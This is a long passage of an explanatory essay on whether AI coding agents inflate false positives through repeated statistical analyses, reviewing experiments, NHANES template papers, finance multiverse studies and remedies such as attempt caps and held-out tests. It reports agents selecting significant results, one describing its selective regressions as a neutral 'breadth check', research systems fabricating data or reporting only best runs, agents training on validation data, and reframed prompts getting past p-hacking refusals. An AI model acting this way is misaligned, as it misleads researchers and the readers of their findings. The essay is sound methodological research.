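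The agents were also inconsistent. On 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis each time, but corrected it for multiple testing in 40 runs and not in the other nine. In 200 runs with the same prompt and restaurant data, but with the state labels shuffled so that there was nothing to find, Sol stated between 12 and 1,252 tests, with a median of 30. A Bonferroni correction would multiply the p-value by that number. The size of an agent's search therefore varies partly by chance, even when the researcher changes nothing.

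### Real studies with a placebo treatment

Real data are messier than simulated data, and an agent might search them differently, so Gunsilius and colleagues used data from three studies published in leading economics journals. One evaluated a workplace wellness programme, one gave mothers financial information and measured how much they worked, and one surveyed consumers about ethical purchases. For the first two, they shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, so that any link between treatment and outcomes was due to chance. For the third, they added a column for an information campaign that had never taken place.

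They made 34 datasets from each of the three studies and ran Luna once on each of the 102 datasets. Luna reported a significant effect of the placebo in all 34 wellness datasets, 33 of the 34 on mothers and 32 of the 34 on consumers, or 97% overall.

A model might have memorised the published results and reported those, so the experimenters renamed the variables, changed the years and removed identifying names. They also searched the logs of 24,542 sessions for the studies' authors and titles and found no mention of them, so the agents are unlikely to have recalled the published results. But Luna had the worst record of the four agents in the simulated trials, so 97% is probably too high for the other three. The agents also worked without the original researchers' preregistration plans, which would have given them an obvious reason to report one particular outcome, whatever its p-value.

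In all these experiments, the agents could run many tests, and their prompt rewarded a striking result. Gunsilius and colleagues did not vary these two factors separately, so their false positive rates can't show how much each contributed. Other studies kept the data fixed and changed the request.

### What the request asks for

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) gave the two agents data from four published political-science papers that had found little or no effect. They ran 640 sessions, varying the pressure to produce a significant result. Under ordinary prompts, the estimates were stable from run to run. When a prompt openly asked for p-hacking, both agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But both searched systematically through specifications when a prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty. This inflated the estimates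 more in observational studies, where analysts have more decisions to make, than in randomised experiments.

The wording determined whether the agents searched. How far a search could move the estimate depended on how many different analyses the data allowed, which is the part the formulas describe. Randomisation gave less protection in Gunsilius and colleagues' trials, probably because their agents could choose the outcome and the group of participants as well as the model.

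Sonnet 5.5 was similarly sensitive to wording. In another exercise, Gunsilius and colleagues supplied the data from a well-known 1994 study of a minimum-wage increase, which covered 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The prompt asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the justifiable analyses. Sonnet declined to choose on that basis in 97% of about 3,000 runs on parts of the data. In one run it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Luna declined in 3 of 3,000 runs and Sol in none.

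Sonnet sometimes recognised the famous study, but it declined just as often when the experimenters disguised the data. Yet the same model led with a false positive in 74% of the simulated trials, where the prompt asked for something "compelling" and "defensible" without mentioning statistics. The two tasks differ in their data as well as their wording, so the comparison is inconclusive. Together with Asher and colleagues' results, though, it suggests that an agent's refusal of a blunt request is poor evidence of how it will respond to a polite one.

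A larger experiment varied both how plausible agents were told a hypothesis was and whether they were told to look for support for it. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran four models from 2025 on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked in people who watch more television news. They fixed the quantity the agents had to estimate and used five prompts. They called the hypothesis implausible in the first, were neutral in the second and called it plausible in the third. In the fourth they asked for specifications that supported the hypothesis within conventional practice, and in the fifth they openly encouraged p-hacking.

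The share of runs that judged the hypothesis supported was higher under the prompt that encouraged p-hacking than under the most sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming one. The share differed modestly between the two prompts that only stated a belief about the hypothesis, so telling agents to search for support had a much larger effect than giving them an opinion.

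An AI auditor read the transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 3,303. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder prompts, but 53% and 57% under the two that asked for support. Some of the extra support therefore came from work with detectable flaws, although results still differed between prompts among the runs that passed. Every run was limited to 250 messages or 60 minutes, so the differences between prompts come from their wording, though the wording may have changed how much of that limit agents used. The true answers to the three questions are unknown, so none of these percentages is a false positive rate.

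### Assigned beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found much larger effects from beliefs alone. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, a short paragraph stating an opinion, followed by an instruction to analyse the question rigorously. No prompt asked for a particular result. On immigration and support for the welfare state, 20 agents had an anti-immigration persona and 20 had a pro-immigration one. The other questions, also with 20 agents per persona, were whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

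The agents' conclusions still followed their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human researchers of opposing views who had analysed the same survey. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any connection with attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained, which can only have come from the choice of analysis.

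An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses. Of 40 analyses that went to three people with PhD-level statistical training, 31 passed by majority vote, although the reviewers often disagreed. A reviewer who sees one finished specification can judge whether it is reasonable but can't tell how it was chosen. In the minimum-wage exercise, two frontier models rated 99.5% of Luna's analyses sound, even though Luna chose among them partly by significance.

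Miao and colleagues also recorded how the gap developed over ten rounds. Each agent fitted ten specifications per round and finally reported one of the 100. The opposing groups had almost identical average estimates after the first round. The gap then widened from round to round as agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and it widened again when they picked a specification to report. In the transcripts, for example, two agents with opposing personas found nearly the same negative association in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

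This measurement comes closest, of those discussed here, to showing what happens as attempts accumulate. The agents moved in the direction of the belief, and additional rounds moved them further. But every agent could try 100 specifications, and the figures for each round are averages over everything the agents tried. An agent that had to stop after the first round could still have reported whichever of its ten results best fit the belief. The data therefore don't show whether agents with ten attempts would have reported fewer false findings than agents with 100.

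The persona effect may also have been short-lived. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts and a corrected version of the data. With Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result as Miao and colleagues. 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant effects in the direction of their persona. No agents using Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported such effects.

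The slanted results disappeared even though the budget stayed at 100 specifications, so a large budget isn't enough to produce them. Luna still selected results in other settings, since it reported a false positive in 98% of the simulated trials. The newer models seem to ignore a stated opinion but still respond to a request for something compelling.

Luna did this in another of Gunsilius and colleagues' tests. In the prompt, a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank wanted to lead a policy brief with the most compelling finding. Luna ran the same regression on six measures of support for the welfare state. All six estimates were negative, which didn't suit the client, and Luna reported the clearest one, with a p-value of 0.012. It wrote in its log that the additional regressions were a "breadth check" and that the results were not driving its decisions. The client's politics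 made little difference, as 13 of 20 runs with this prompt led with the same analysis, compared with 11 of 20 when the client was anti-immigration. The strength of the result mattered more. When the experimenters reran Luna on parts of the data, it chose this analysis in 79 of 500 runs where the result looked at least as strong as the original, and in 32 of 500 where it looked weaker.

The prompt's wording may also change an agent's conclusions without making it search more. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* compared a default prompt with a biased one on the same immigration question. Claude Code fitted an average of 55 models per run under the default prompt and 43 under the biased one, and Codex fitted 18 and 14. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the drop may be chance, but nothing suggests that the biased prompt made the agents search more. Verdicts in favour of the hypothesis still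 rose slightly, from 2 to 5 of 20 runs for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 of 20 for Codex, though with so few runs those changes could also be chance.

### Searches in everyday use

Researchers wrote the prompts in these experiments to test the agents. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes what Meta employees asked of an agent that helps them with A/B tests. An A/B test shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they behave. The employees usually wanted their new version to win. One asked whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the treatment group's result was significant. Another said the result would become significant without a certain date and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it.

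Such requests occasionally worked. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended p-hacking techniques, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings. Daley and colleagues liken the request for valid reasons to the reframed prompts that got past refusals in Asher and colleagues' experiment.

The question about seven-day periods involves many attempts. A four-week test includes four separate weeks, and if their results were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one would be significant by luck. The test also includes 22 overlapping seven-day periods, which raise the chance further. Because the employee types one request and gets an answer in seconds, they may not realise how many comparisons it involved.

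Meta designed the agent so that fixed code, rather than the language model, does every calculation and produces every number in its reports. This guards against invented figures and arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't stop employees from picking the best week out of four. The company now checks completed sessions for such searches. Daley and colleagues don't say how common they are, so the report shows that they happen in ordinary work but not how many product decisions they affect. Its evidence also doesn't separate the effect of making more comparisons from the effect of how requests were worded, because the employees who wanted a particular answer were the ones who asked for more comparisons.

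Automated research systems can search for favorable results without being asked to. According to Library Learning Space, the computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues examined two systems that carry out machine-learning experiments, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2. Both sometimes made up data and sometimes ran an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome.

### Hundreds of papers from one health survey

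Researchers rarely report how many analyses they tried, but sometimes the attempts are visible because each one became a separate paper. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a large American survey of health, diet and laboratory measurements that anyone can download. Suchak and colleagues (*Explosion of formulaic research articles*, PLOS Biology, 2025) found 341 papers from the previous decade that used it to link a single factor to a single health condition. An average of four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, while 190 appeared in 2024 up to early October.

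The survey covers hundreds of possible factors and dozens of conditions, which gives thousands of such pairs, and a template paper needs only one that is significant. Suchak and colleagues looked more closely at 28 papers on depression, and the results of only 13 remained significant after they corrected for the number of associations tested. They also found papers that used only some of the available survey years or participants without clearly justifying the choice, which suggests that researchers searched for significant results within individual papers as well as across them.

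The depression papers resemble the tests by Denton's ten statisticians, with the attempts spread across many authors. The number of attempts raises the risk of false discoveries here, even without a badly worded request. The 15 results that failed the correction aren't necessarily false, because a stricter threshold also removes some real effects. But the correction covered only published associations. If the authors tried others and dropped them, the count of 13 is too high.

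AI's role is less certain. Suchak and colleagues inferred it from the timing of the surge and the papers' uniform style, and most of the papers predate the coding agents that became widespread in 2025. Whether or not AI produced the 2024 papers, producing more of them has become very cheap. Miao and colleagues used the same survey for their question about coffee, and analyses across their experiments averaged $1.68 and about 15 minutes each.

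### Varying the budget alone

None of these studies randomly assigned different numbers of attempts to otherwise identical agents. Such an experiment would give one model the same prompt and the same simulated trials with no effects, and vary only the number of tests allowed, for instance 1, 5, 20 or 100. The fixed-budget formula predicts false positive rates of 5%, 23%, 64% and 99%. The last three rates would be lower if the tests overlapped or if the model did not always lead with the smallest p-value. Repeating the experiment with a neutral prompt that asks only whether the programme works would show how much the effect of the budget depends on the prompt.

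Testing eight combinations of budget and prompt with 200 runs each would take 1,600 runs. At Miao and colleagues' price for a run with 100 specifications, this would cost less than $2,700. The standard error of each estimated false positive rate would be at most 3.5 percentage points.

Enforcing the limit is the harder part. An agent with one permitted regression could first compare the average outcomes of the treatment and comparison groups, then use its regression on the largest difference. It would have officially made one attempt after making 18 in effect. In 98% of Luna's runs on parts of the data in the minimum-wage exercise, the agent did some analysis before writing its first script. The experimenters would therefore have to keep the data on a separate server, let the agent see outcomes only by requesting a test, and count every request.

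The results would help researchers choose a remedy. If the false positive rate rises with the budget under both prompts, a cap on attempts would help however researchers phrase their requests. If it rises only when the prompt asks for something compelling, a neutral prompt might prevent many of the same false positives without limiting how much the agent explores. If the rate is high at every budget above about five attempts, a cap would have to be very low to make much difference.

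## The case that cheap iteration does limited harm

Until someone runs an experiment like that, one can reasonably argue that extra attempts do less damage than the formulas predict. Coding agents often repeat themselves. Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test data for years with little apparent harm, and crude data mining has turned up real patterns in the stock market. Agents can also check findings about as easily as they produce them.

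### How far repeated runs spread

An agent that fits 300 nearly identical regressions has made far fewer than 300 independent attempts. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359. The researchers coded every model on 174 choices, such as which countries to include, and found that 35% of Claude Code's models and 26% of Codex's matched another model from the same agent on all 174. Two Codex models typically shared 70% of the choices that appeared in either, compared with about 45% for Claude Code and for human teams. The conclusions were also similar, with few runs of either agent and only 8 of 72 human teams judging the hypothesis supported.

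Those runs used a neutral prompt, yet about 23% of Claude Code's estimates and 39% of Codex's were significant in one direction or the other. A typical Claude Code run therefore contained roughly a dozen significant estimates to choose from. Another prompt told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but the number of Claude Code runs that judged the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 of 20. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5.

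Claude Code often found support for the hypothesis without having stated a standard for it, and rarely by relaxing one it had stated. Twelve of its 20 plans contained no rule for deciding whether the evidence supported the hypothesis, and at least ten of those runs found support. Conclusions can therefore vary even when estimates are stable. In an earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, the same researchers caution that they studied only one dataset and two agents.

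*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), the 150-agent study of stock-market data, reports in more detail how much the agents' answers differed on each of six questions about SPY, a fund that tracks large American companies. The table gives the range that contains the middle half of the estimated trends and the choice that explained most of the variation.

| What changed between 2015 and 2024? | Middle half of estimates, % a year | Most influential choice, and share of variation explained |
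|---|---|---|
| Gap between buying and selling prices | −6.6 to −6.2 | logarithms or raw values (88%) |
| Volatility within the day | 3.0 to 3.5 | logarithms or raw values (21%) |
| Market efficiency | −0.7 to 1.7 | absolute or signed deviations (17%) |
| Gross profit of those who supply liquidity | 2.3 to 7.6 | how to weight trades (14%) |
| Effect of trades on prices | −13.2 to −2.9 | which measure to use (62%) |
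| Trading volume | −4.6 to 6.1 | dollars or shares (95%) |

Ninety agents measured trading volume in dollars and found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while 60 measured it in shares and found a fall of about 4.6%. Both results are correct, because the price of a share roughly doubled over the period. Agents that chose the same measure got almost the same number, so the 150 runs amount to about two distinct analyses on this question. But the two have opposite signs, so a researcher who wanted to report either a rise or a fall would need to run each only once. Even two independent attempts per claim raise the false discovery rate in the running example from 36% to 48%.

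The agents also tried a narrower range of methods than people do. All 150 estimated a straight-line trend, compared with only 35% of the human analyses in the original study. Menkveld (2026), that study's lead author, reports that some human estimates fell below −100,000%, while the AI estimates had no such extreme negative values. In *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), whose abstract appeared on the blog Marginal Revolution, Serafin Grundl likewise found that AI systems and human economists produced similar typical estimates, but that the human estimates had wider tails.

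Switching models widens the range again. On market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Sonnet 4.6 measured how strongly successive price changes are correlated, while every agent running Opus 4.6 compared price variation over short and long intervals. A researcher who reruns one model will mostly get repeats, but trying several models produces attempts that overlap less. Bertran and colleagues varied both the model and the prompt, and found that independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis, even after an audit removed flawed runs.

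In a larger project, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) measured how quickly a result weakens as the analysis moves away from the original. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of a set of defensible choices. Agents re-estimated the main claims of 324 papers under 62,409 specifications. Among claims the agents could reproduce, the original paper's specification supported the claim 81% of the time. The average fell to 64% with one choice changed and to 47% with three or more changed. Results from neighbouring specifications clearly overlap, but a few changes are often enough to get a different answer.

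In Gunsilius and colleagues' trials, hundreds of stated tests produced false positives no more often than 15 to 41 independent attempts would. More than half of the false claims still came out significant.

### Years of reused test data

Machine-learning researchers face a version of this problem. They train a model on one set of examples and measure its accuracy on another, often a public test set that thousands of others also use. Everyone sees the scores and adjusts the next model accordingly. In theory, the field could end up with models that do well on the test examples and worse on new ones.

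Two studies from 2019 suggested that repeated use of the same test data had mostly not led to overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) summarise both in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used collections of labelled images, by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets had largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see a public ranking during the contest but the final ranking uses separate data.

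Similarity between models may be part of the explanation. Mania and colleagues argued, also in 2019, that models in ordinary use make very similar predictions, so testing another one adds little to the chance that some model scores well by luck. Bertran, Roth and Wu used AI agents to test the related idea that a successful strategy made up of a few familiar choices can't contain much information about the quirks of a particular test set.

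The researchers had Claude Opus agents develop models for eight tasks, using scores on a validation set, which is data set aside for comparing candidate models. Some agents ran several hundred iterations. The researchers then summarised each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens, or fragments of words, and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had never seen the validation scores. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the original model's performance or beat it. Scores on another dataset that the original agents never saw also stayed close to the validation scores. In another version of the experiment, agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best, and they did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores.

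This is good evidence that an automated search can run for hundreds of iterations without producing false improvements. But most of these tasks had validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard error on 5,000 examples is about 0.4 percentage points. The best of 100 equally good models would look about one point better than it is, or less if the models made similar mistakes. In the earlier example, the same amount of searching made a useless training programme appear to raise employment by five points. The machine-learning agents were also looking for improvements big enough to detect from a yes-or-no answer.

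The result also depended on what the agents could see and what the prompt asked for. In a deliberately harsh version, the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added errors to the labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Some agents had trained their models on the validation examples.

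Other research agents have had trouble under less extreme conditions. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on past Kaggle competitions in which agents submitted whichever of their solutions had the best validation score. Choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain is luck, because the highest test score partly reflects favourable errors in the test, but choosing by validation score still led the agents to submit worse solutions.

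Hambardzumyan and colleagues trace the problem to noisy evaluation rather than to memorised data. Bugs inflated some scores, and randomly re-splitting the data let weaker solutions win by luck. The researchers used constant splits, hid the answers from the agents and set aside separate data for choosing the final solution. Their system then kept improving, beating about 82% of human entrants after 24 hours and about 83% after 72. But in a search for a significant result, noise produces false positives even when nobody memorises anything. Their system avoided much of this harm by choosing the final solution using data that had not guided the search.

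Gao and Xiao's multiverse analysis of 324 finance papers tests the effect of reuse outside machine learning. The papers draw on only 13 natural experiments, which are events such as a change in trading rules that affect some companies and not others. Claims based on the most heavily reused experiments were no less robust on average. Within an experiment, however, later papers did somewhat worse, with the share of specifications that had the published sign falling by 2.4 percentage points for every ten earlier papers. This may be because researchers test the most plausible effects first, which would lower the base rate of true effects in later papers even if nobody searched harder.

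### Mining the stock market

A crude version of data mining, a term critics in finance have long used as an insult, performed strikingly well in a study by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They mechanically combined 242 company figures, mostly from annual accounts, into about 29,000 ratios. They then ranked stocks by each ratio and calculated what an investor would have earned by buying those at one end of the ranking and selling those at the other. They kept ratios whose average return was at least two standard errors from zero, whether or not the ratios made economic sense.

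They then compared the survivors with about 200 predictors from published research. Once they had rescaled every strategy to earn 1% a month in the original data, the published predictors earned 0.53% a month in later years and the mined ones 0.51%. Mining data from 1963 to 1980 also uncovered themes that academics published only decades later, such as the lower returns of companies that invest heavily.

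Much of this success is due to the base rate, because even an indiscriminate search finds real patterns when there are this many. Each year, Chen and colleagues sorted all the strategies by their average return over the previous 30 years. The lowest fifth averaged about 4.2 standard errors below zero, compared with about 1.4 if none of the ratios predicted anything. That fifth had lost 0.59% a month, and it lost another 0.49% a month in the following year. An investor could have profited by reversing the trades.

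The search also differed from an economist's specification search, which makes many attempts at one claim. Chen and colleagues tested many ratios, each a separate claim, in much the same way and kept everything that passed. Testing more claims needn't raise the false discovery rate if the extra claims are as plausible as the old ones, as in the earlier arithmetic for 10,000 claims.

The comparison with peer review is less favorable to data mining than it sounds, because strategies from both lost about half their returns. Chen and colleagues write that it is hard to reject the possibility that "the academic discovery process is, itself, data mining". Mined strategies also did worse when larger companies were given more weight, losing roughly 60% of their returns in the following year. After 2004, returns on the early themes averaged only 40% of their level before 1981. Some of that decline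 probably came from investors learning about the patterns, so it doesn't show that the original findings were false. But it does mean that a search can find a real pattern and still give a poor estimate of its future returns.

### The same agents can check the results

In 2006, Glaeser hoped that cheap computing would help rivals expose weak findings. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, writes that a reader can now ask Claude Code to reproduce a paper's analysis and add variations, which few human reviewers would have the patience to do. She thinks a large replication project that once took years may become a summer's work for one graduate student, and that fragile results will be harder to publish.

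The early results support the prediction about scrutiny. In one project that Gao and Xiao cite, human replication teams needed an average of 13 working days per article, even with the authors' data and code. Gao and Xiao's own assessment of ten papers took only hours of agent time per paper, and it found that five contained explicit assurances that a result was robust when the paper's own data showed otherwise. In the 324-paper project, an average of 68% of specifications kept the published sign, but only 25% kept it with a p-value below 0.10. Authors had not mentioned 42% of the choices that agents considered most threatening to their claims.

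However, these checks mostly reuse the original data. Greater overlap between attempts reduces the harm a search does, as the sceptics argue, but it also makes a check with another specification less informative. If the estimates from two specifications have a correlation of 0.9 and chance pushes one to 2.5 standard errors above zero, the other will also be significant about 75% of the time, so such a fluke will pass most of its robustness checks.

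Agreement between agents can also come from copying. In the stock-market study, written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, which added no new evidence, and the range of the middle half of their estimates for the gap between buying and selling prices shrank by 98%. The top reports disagreed on how to measure trading volume, and 78 of the 90 agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

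Hullman ran into another difficulty when she gave data from one of her studies to Claude Code and asked for a multiverse analysis. Claude Code summarised the results by counting how many specifications gave a significant result. She objects that specifications are not random draws from a population, so the share that is significant is not the probability that the claim is true. One specification out of 100 may be right and the rest wrong.

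Hullman extends the objection to journals and conferences in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026). She supports automated checks for fake citations, plagiarism and results that the authors' own code can't reproduce, because a paper that fails one of these isn't what it claims to be. She opposes automatically rejecting or ranking papers by robustness, replication or preregistration (filing an analysis plan before collecting data). A real effect can fail to replicate because the new study is too small, and a false one can replicate repeatedly because every study shares the same measurement error. Requiring preregistration penalises exploratory work, and a result from data used twice can still be valid if the statistics account for the reuse. Authors would also put effort into passing any such filter instead of improving their theory or measurement.

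She doesn't think it is enough to leave the final decision to human reviewers, because they tend to rely on whatever a system flags. She asks the makers of review tools to specify what each check measures, which decision it should inform and how it could mislead. For example, a low robustness score might send a paper to an expert, along with cases of good research that scored badly.

Gao and Xiao's agents found the original data or code for only 20 of the 324 papers and otherwise rebuilt the data from current databases, sometimes with substitutes. Claims whose original estimate the agents could reproduce held up in 41% of specifications, compared with 14% for the rest. With an automatic filter, the agents' failure to rebuild the data would therefore have counted against some authors. Gao and Xiao also say that a credible study need not hold in every defensible specification.

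Checking also has to increase enough to offset the extra searching that automation allows. Hullman cites a model by Fishman and Sekeres in which the roughly 50 robustness checks in a typical economics paper would have to grow to about 7,000 to keep the false discovery rate at its previous level. She doubts that reviewers would know how to interpret so many.

### When extra attempts do little damage

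Searching is least harmful when real effects are large compared with the error in the estimates. Suppose the researchers testing the 1,000 claims have four times as many participants, so that a real effect is typically 5.6 standard errors instead of 2.8. Suppose also that readers believe only estimates at least 4 standard errors from zero. Even with 100 independent attempts at each claim, only about 6 of the 900 false claims would pass. About 95 of the 100 true claims would pass at the first attempt, so the false discovery rate would be around 6%. With the original sample size, only about 12 true claims would pass at the first attempt, so the same threshold would either exclude most real effects or encourage researchers to search for them.

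How much the overlap between attempts limits false discoveries depends on what the agent can change. If 100 attempts are equivalent to two independent ones, the false discovery rate is 48%, and it rises to 83% if they are equivalent to 15. The rate will usually be closer to 48% for an economist who lets the agent vary only the control variables than for one who also lets it choose the outcome and the participants.

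New data can undo the effect of even an unrestricted search. After 100 independent attempts at each of the 1,000 claims, researchers have 100 true findings and 895 false ones. If they test each finding once more on fresh data, with the analysis fixed beforehand, 80 true and 45 false findings remain. The false discovery rate is back to 36%, the same as if they had tested each claim only once, and another fresh test brings it down to about 3%. The first round alone requires 995 new tests. Stock markets produce new returns every month, and machine-learning researchers can often set aside thousands of examples, but an economist studying job training has to recruit more applicants and then wait a year, even with a coding agent, to see who finds work.

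## Capping the number of attempts

An economist who would have to wait a year for fresh data can instead limit the number of analyses run on the existing data. This iteration budget might allow a coding agent at most three analyses of any one claim. The rule is simple, and a server that holds the outcome data can enforce it by refusing any request after the third.

A cap also limits false positives without requiring a model of how the agent searches. If the server reveals only whether each analysis was significant, all failures look alike to the agent, so its plan for what to try next amounts to a list fixed in advance. The chance that a false claim passes then can't exceed 5% times the number of attempts, however much the attempts overlap, so a cap of three guarantees a false positive rate of at most 15%. If the server also shows the estimates, the agent can use them to pick a more promising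 second analysis, and the guarantee weakens. McCloskey and Michaillat's stricter thresholds, by contrast, depend on how likely researchers are to complete another attempt, which nobody has measured for people who use agents.

But a 15% error rate still produces many false findings when most claims are false. With a cap of three in the running example, researchers report 99 true findings and 128 false ones, so 56% are false. With a cap of one, they report 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% are false. Researchers must test each claim at least once, so a cap alone can't bring the share of false findings below 36%.

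### Preregistration as a cap of one

Preregistration works as a cap of one attempt, because readers can separate the analysis that researchers filed in advance from anything they tried afterwards.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Michelle Vaccaro proposes a template for behavioural experiments on AI models. Researchers would state the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rule for discarding refusals and malformed answers, the main outcome and the statistical test. This much detail is necessary because, in Vaccaro's anchoring example, 2,430 combinations of such choices produced contradictory results. A plan may still depend on early results if the researcher writes the rule beforehand. For example, a researcher could commit to using harder questions from a reserve set if the models get more than 90% right in a pilot. Researchers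 can also explore freely if they label the results as exploratory.

The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, because preregistration can restrain researchers when cost no longer does. Reviews of published research are a precedent, since researchers now widely support registering them in advance even though anyone can reanalyse the existing literature almost for free.

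A more serious problem is that researchers can try many versions first and then register whichever one worked. With human participants they would have to pay for the study twice, but with AI models the extra search costs a few dollars. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried during development, and requires them to attest that data collection hasn't begun. Researchers can still lie, though a dated public record makes lying riskier.

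Even honest disclosure doesn't solve the problem for existing data. If an economist has already seen fifteen regressions on a job-training data set, registering the sixteenth doesn't make it a first attempt. Someone who experiments on AI models can at least collect new answers after registering, so that luck in the earlier answers doesn't affect the result. But if the registered prompt was the best of fifteen, the new answers may confirm an effect that appears only with that wording.

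### Searching first and testing once

Researchers can also leave the search unlimited and cap only the number of final tests. They hold back some data, let the agent search the rest, then test the selected result once on the held-back data without changing the analysis. The table compares this approach with ordinary caps in the running example.

| Rule | True findings | False findings | False discovery rate |
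|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts per claim | 100 | 895 | 90% |
| Cap of three | 99 | 128 | 56% |
| Cap of one | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 100 attempts, then one test on new data | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 100 attempts, then two tests on separate new data | 64 | 2 | 3% |
| 100 attempts on half the sample, one test on the other half | 51 | 45 | 47% |
| 100 attempts on a third, one test on each other third | 13 | 2 | 14% |

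One test on new data gives the same error rate as a cap of one, but researchers can explore before committing to an analysis. A second test does far better than any cap. Both results assume that the new data are as plentiful as the old. The last two rows cover researchers who have to divide an existing sample. Halving it reduces a typical real effect from 2.8 standard errors to 2.0, so the held-back test detects only about half of the true claims. After a three-way split, only 13 of the 100 true claims pass both tests.

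Researchers can improve these figures by requiring the result on the held-back data to point in the same direction as the selected one. A false claim then passes 2.5% of the time, so one test on new data leaves about 22 false findings instead of 45, and the false discovery rate falls from 36% to 22%. Preregistering the predicted direction has the same effect.

### Three searches for a better forecast

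Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, combined a cap with a held-back test. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, asked Claude Code to find a rule for choosing, in real time, the two settings of a method that combines forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Diebold and Shin published the method in 2019 without such a rule. It drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality. The simple average of the 23 professional forecasts is hard to beat, because weighting the forecasters differently requires estimating the weights from little data. With settings chosen in hindsight, the method could reduce the typical error from 1.50 to 1.40 percentage points.

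The agent could edit only one script. A separate program, which the agent was not allowed to change, ran the script on 65 quarters between 2000 and 2016, using only the data available before each forecast, and returned the typical error. The agent kept a change if the error fell and undid it otherwise. A log listed every attempt, including the failures.

Shin ran three searches with a budget of about 200 attempts each. A program stopped launching new sessions once the log reached 200 rows, but a session already under way could continue. The agents therefore made 232, 228 and 201 attempts, or 661 in all. A strict cap would have required the scoring program to reject further requests.

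All three searches produced a method that beat the simple average on the search data. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after that, and scored each winning method on it once. The table gives each method's error as a percentage of the simple average's, so values below 100% are improvements. The last column comes from a check in which Shin rebuilt the whole data set from current sources.

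| Search | 2000–2016 (searched) | 2017–2025 (held back) | Held back, without 2020 | Held back, rebuilt data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85.8% | 94.5% | 86.1% | 94.6% |
| Second | 51.0% | 81.1% | 73.9% | 80.8% |
| Third | 80.8% | 108.9% | 116.5% | 96.2% |

The third method's error went from 19% smaller than the simple average's to 9% larger. On the rebuilt data its error was 4% smaller, so the safest reading is that its advantage disappeared, not that it was worse than the average. The other two methods still beat the average, but by less. But 36 quarters, four of them in the first year of the pandemic, contain little information, and none of the improvements on the held-back data is statistically significant.

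A tighter cap would probably not have separated the good methods from the bad one. Shin also scored two intermediate versions from each search on the held-back data. In the third search, both did slightly better than the final version, which suggests the agent should have stopped sooner, although the rebuilt data had the opposite pattern. In the first two searches, the intermediate versions were within 3% of the simple average, and nearly all the improvement came with the final version. A cap low enough to stop the third search early could easily have stopped the other two before they found anything useful.

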